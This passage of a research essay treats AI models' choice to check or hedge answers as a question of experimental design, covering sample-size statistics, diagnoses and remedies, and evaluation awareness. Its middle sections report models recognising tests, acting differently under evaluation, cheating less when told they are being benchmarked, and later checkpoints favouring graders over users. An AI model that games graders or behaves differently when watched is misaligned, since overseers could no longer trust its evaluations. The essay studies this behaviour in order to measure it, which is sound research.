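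The same ambiguity affects checking. A model that checks half of its answers may always check the same half of the problems, or it may check each problem on half of the attempts. One attempt per problem isn't enough to distinguish these two patterns.

The precision of a measured rate depends on the number of attempts n and the true rate p:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The measured rate will be within two standard errors of the true rate about 95 percent of the time. The table shows the standard errors for rates near 50 percent, where they are largest.

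| Attempts in each condition | Standard error of one rate | Standard error of the difference between two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 points | 29 points |
| 25 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |

Even with 100 attempts in each condition, a ten-point gain from a check on a single problem is hard to distinguish from chance, so reliable conclusions have to come from groups of problems.

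More attempts at the same problem can't replace more problems. Suppose the true benefit of checking varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 20 points, and researchers can run 2,500 attempts in each condition.

| Problems | Attempts at each problem, per condition | Standard error of the average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 25 | 2.4 points |
| 500 | 5 | 1.7 points |
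| 2,500 | 1 | 1.5 points |

With only 25 problems, even unlimited attempts would leave a standard error of 4 points, because those 25 may not be typical. One attempt at each of 2,500 problems would give the most precise estimate of the average benefit. But to judge a model's choices, researchers also need to know which problems benefit and how consistently the model checks them, so 25 attempts at each of a few hundred problems is a reasonable compromise.

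Similar problems also provide less information than unrelated ones. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the correlation between results on questions in the same family was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the 12 best models. By the standard formula for grouped data, the 544 questions therefore provide about as much information as 340 to 430 unrelated ones.

Noise can also make it look as if a model could choose better. Suppose checking has no effect on any problem, and researchers measure accuracy with 25 attempts in each condition. If they pick whichever condition scored higher on each problem, the picks will score about 5.6 points above the average of the two conditions by chance. The model would appear to have missed that gain by choosing badly. To avoid this, researchers can use half the attempts to find the better condition for each problem and the other half to measure how much better it is.

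### From results to remedies

A failure to check or hedge well can have several causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Diagnosis | Results for checking | Results for hedging | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it | It misses most planted errors even when it has to check | It states similar confidence in right and wrong answers | Train the skill, for example on repairs of the model's own mistakes, or supply a tool |
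| It can but doesn't | Required checks clearly help, but it rarely checks when free to choose | It admits low confidence when asked but gives no warning | Change the prompt or the reward, for example by penalizing wrong answers |
| It does it without benefit | It checks often but is equally accurate with checks forbidden | It warns about nearly every answer | Teach another kind of check, or penalize warnings on right answers |
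| It does it on the wrong problems | Checks help on some problems, but it mostly checks others | It warns more often about right answers than wrong ones | Train on varied problems with a cost for each check, or have a separate program trigger checks |

A single model can have several of these weaknesses at once. For example, it might be unable to check a long count, and able to check factors but seldom do it. Averaged over all four kinds of problem, the model would appear to check occasionally and gain a little, which fits none of the rows.

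"Without benefit" is the hardest verdict to justify. With 50 problems of one kind and 25 attempts in each condition, the standard error of the average benefit is about 3.5 points under the same assumptions as before, so a measured benefit of zero is compatible with a true benefit of 6 points. Researchers should decide beforehand what size of benefit is too small to matter and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. They should also confirm that the same kind of check helps other models, since the check may not suit the task.

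Trying to fix a problem can also test the diagnosis. Suppose researchers conclude that a model can check its work but doesn't, so they reward it for well-placed checks. If the model then repairs more planted errors even when it is required to check, the original diagnosis was incomplete.

### When a model recognizes a test

The main threat to such a study is that a model may choose its strategies differently when it believes it is being tested or graded. The results would then describe its behavior in tests, which may not predict its behavior with users well.

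Models often recognize when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it studied distinguished internally between evaluation and ordinary use. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

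It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. According to *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added or removed sentences about being in a test in the traces of open-weight models and found limited effects on behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

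A model's belief about what a test is for may matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective and telling it an incorrect one both changed its success rate substantially, but in opposite directions.

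A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted the model to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The share of runs in which the model took a shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent, compared with a fall from 57 to 53 percent for the earlier Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative. The result may in fact agree with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

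These studies also show that researchers can't apply a standard correction, because the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study looked worse in tests than in use, while Fable 5.2 behaved better when it was told about the benchmark. Counting how often a model recognizes a test isn't enough either. Anthropic reported that 43 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little or nothing about how the model's behavior changed as a result.

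None of these experiments measured checking or hedging. A model might check everything if it treats the test as a measure of accuracy, or nothing if it treats the test as a measure of efficiency. In either case, it could behave differently when a user asks the same question.

Researchers can make the problems look less like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models recognize a given benchmark, which could help researchers remove the problems that look most like a test before the study begins. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* goes further by starting from real conversations with identifying details removed. But OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't get such conversations because they are private.

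A complete study would also record when a model's text expresses suspicion. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a graded scale for this. Researchers shouldn't discard those runs, though, because that would bring back the selection problem.

### Beliefs as a factor in the design

A better approach is to vary what the model believes and measure the effect. The simplest way is to add a line to the prompt. Researchers would tell the model in some runs that a test measures accuracy, tell it in others that the test measures brevity, and add nothing in the rest. If the model checks the same problems in all three cases, its beliefs about the test probably have little effect on which problems it checks.

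A capable model may not believe such a line, or may treat it as part of the test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model followed the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that. The researchers therefore changed models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, as in the experiment on broken promises.

They also used this method on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to build a list in a single expression or with a loop. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers single expressions and users prefer loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

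grader gap = rate of single expressions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

The two preferences have to conflict. If the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might write single expressions because it inferred that users liked them too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from o3's training, pitting the grader in turn against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the others. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. So the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any belief the documents taught them.

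The evidence comes from a single training run, and on two of the four main coding tests the increase was small or uncertain. A gap near zero would also be hard to interpret, because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task.

The same method could show whether a model checks for the grader or for the user. One copy would learn that graders reward visible checks while users want quick answers, and the other would learn the reverse. These are invented checking rates:

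| What the copy learned | Problems where checks rarely help | Problems where checks often help |
|---|---|---|
| Graders want checks, users want speed | 70% | 90% |
| Graders want speed, users want checks | 10% | 80% |
| Grader gap | 60 points | 10 points |

This model makes most of its useful checks whatever it believes about graders, but it makes most of its needless checks only when it believes a grader will reward them. Averaging over problems where checking is useful and problems where it is needless would show a gap of 35 points and hide this difference. A study of hedging could teach one copy of the model that graders reward confident answers while users want warnings, and teach the other copy the reverse.

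If the belief that graders want checks leads to more written checks but does not increase repairs of the planted errors, the extra checks are probably there for the grader to read.

The documents should describe only what each party wants, as Højmark and colleagues' did. If they described models checking their work, a copy might just imitate that behavior. Training on the documents may also make a copy better or worse at checking than the original, so researchers would have to repeat the required and forbidden conditions for each copy. Repeating them at only the first and last checkpoints would add 160,000 attempts.

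### Where the comparison with children breaks down

If one model makes 320,000 attempts, they are all samples of a single individual, whereas a study of 60 children samples 60. They are enough for conclusions about that model, but conclusions about reasoning models in general require several training runs and models from several developers. Even the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* come from only three companies, and models from the same company probably share much of their training.

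A model's variety also depends partly on a setting. The sampling temperature controls how often a model departs from its most probable next token. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model starts a check 60 percent of the time and answers at once the other 40 percent. If one token decides between them, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling them:

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 69 percent

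Siegler treated a child's use of several strategies on the same problem as a fact about the child. In a model, that variety could disappear when the temperature changes. At a temperature of 0, for example, the model would check every time. Researchers should use the temperature that users get, keep it the same at every checkpoint, and repeat part of the study at a different temperature.

Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, and its effect varies with the model and the task. When Kelly and colleagues lowered it from high to low for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of mathematical and algorithmic families that the model got right on all 16 tries fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent. The share of vision families fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent. The related Gemini 4 Neon did about as well overall at low effort as at its highest setting. A model may therefore need checks at one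 setting but not another, so it makes sense to treat each setting as a separate solver.

Memorized answers could also spoil the results. In studies of children, recalling the answer to 8 + 5 is one of the strategies being studied. But a model that saw a test problem in training may recall the answer and still write out a solution and a check. It will then be right with or without the check, so the check will look useless. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how benchmark answers leak onto the public web through papers, blog posts and code sites.

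Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for this reason. A study that follows a model through training could also generate new problems from the same templates for each checkpoint. Publishing the protocol is also risky, because later models may learn from it how to recognize the test. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests that developers keep descriptions of specific tests out of training data, but acknowledges that the argument for this still relies heavily on intuition.

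The categories of strategy may also fit models badly. People check their work by rereading, recomputing and substituting, but models may have or need other strategies. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model, usually a small one, made a mistake in a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model derived the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Repeating the calculation would have confirmed the steps but could still have missed the error. Catching it required comparing the last line with the one before it, a strategy that a list based on children's arithmetic might not include.

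Researchers could therefore have an algorithm group some of the passages without preset labels, as Venhoff and colleagues did, and check whether the groups match the human categories. A category is worth keeping if it predicts something other than the wording of the trace, such as which planted errors the model repairs. If "rereading" and "recomputing" catch the same errors with the same amount of computation in a given model, the study can treat them as one strategy there, even if they are clearly different in a child.
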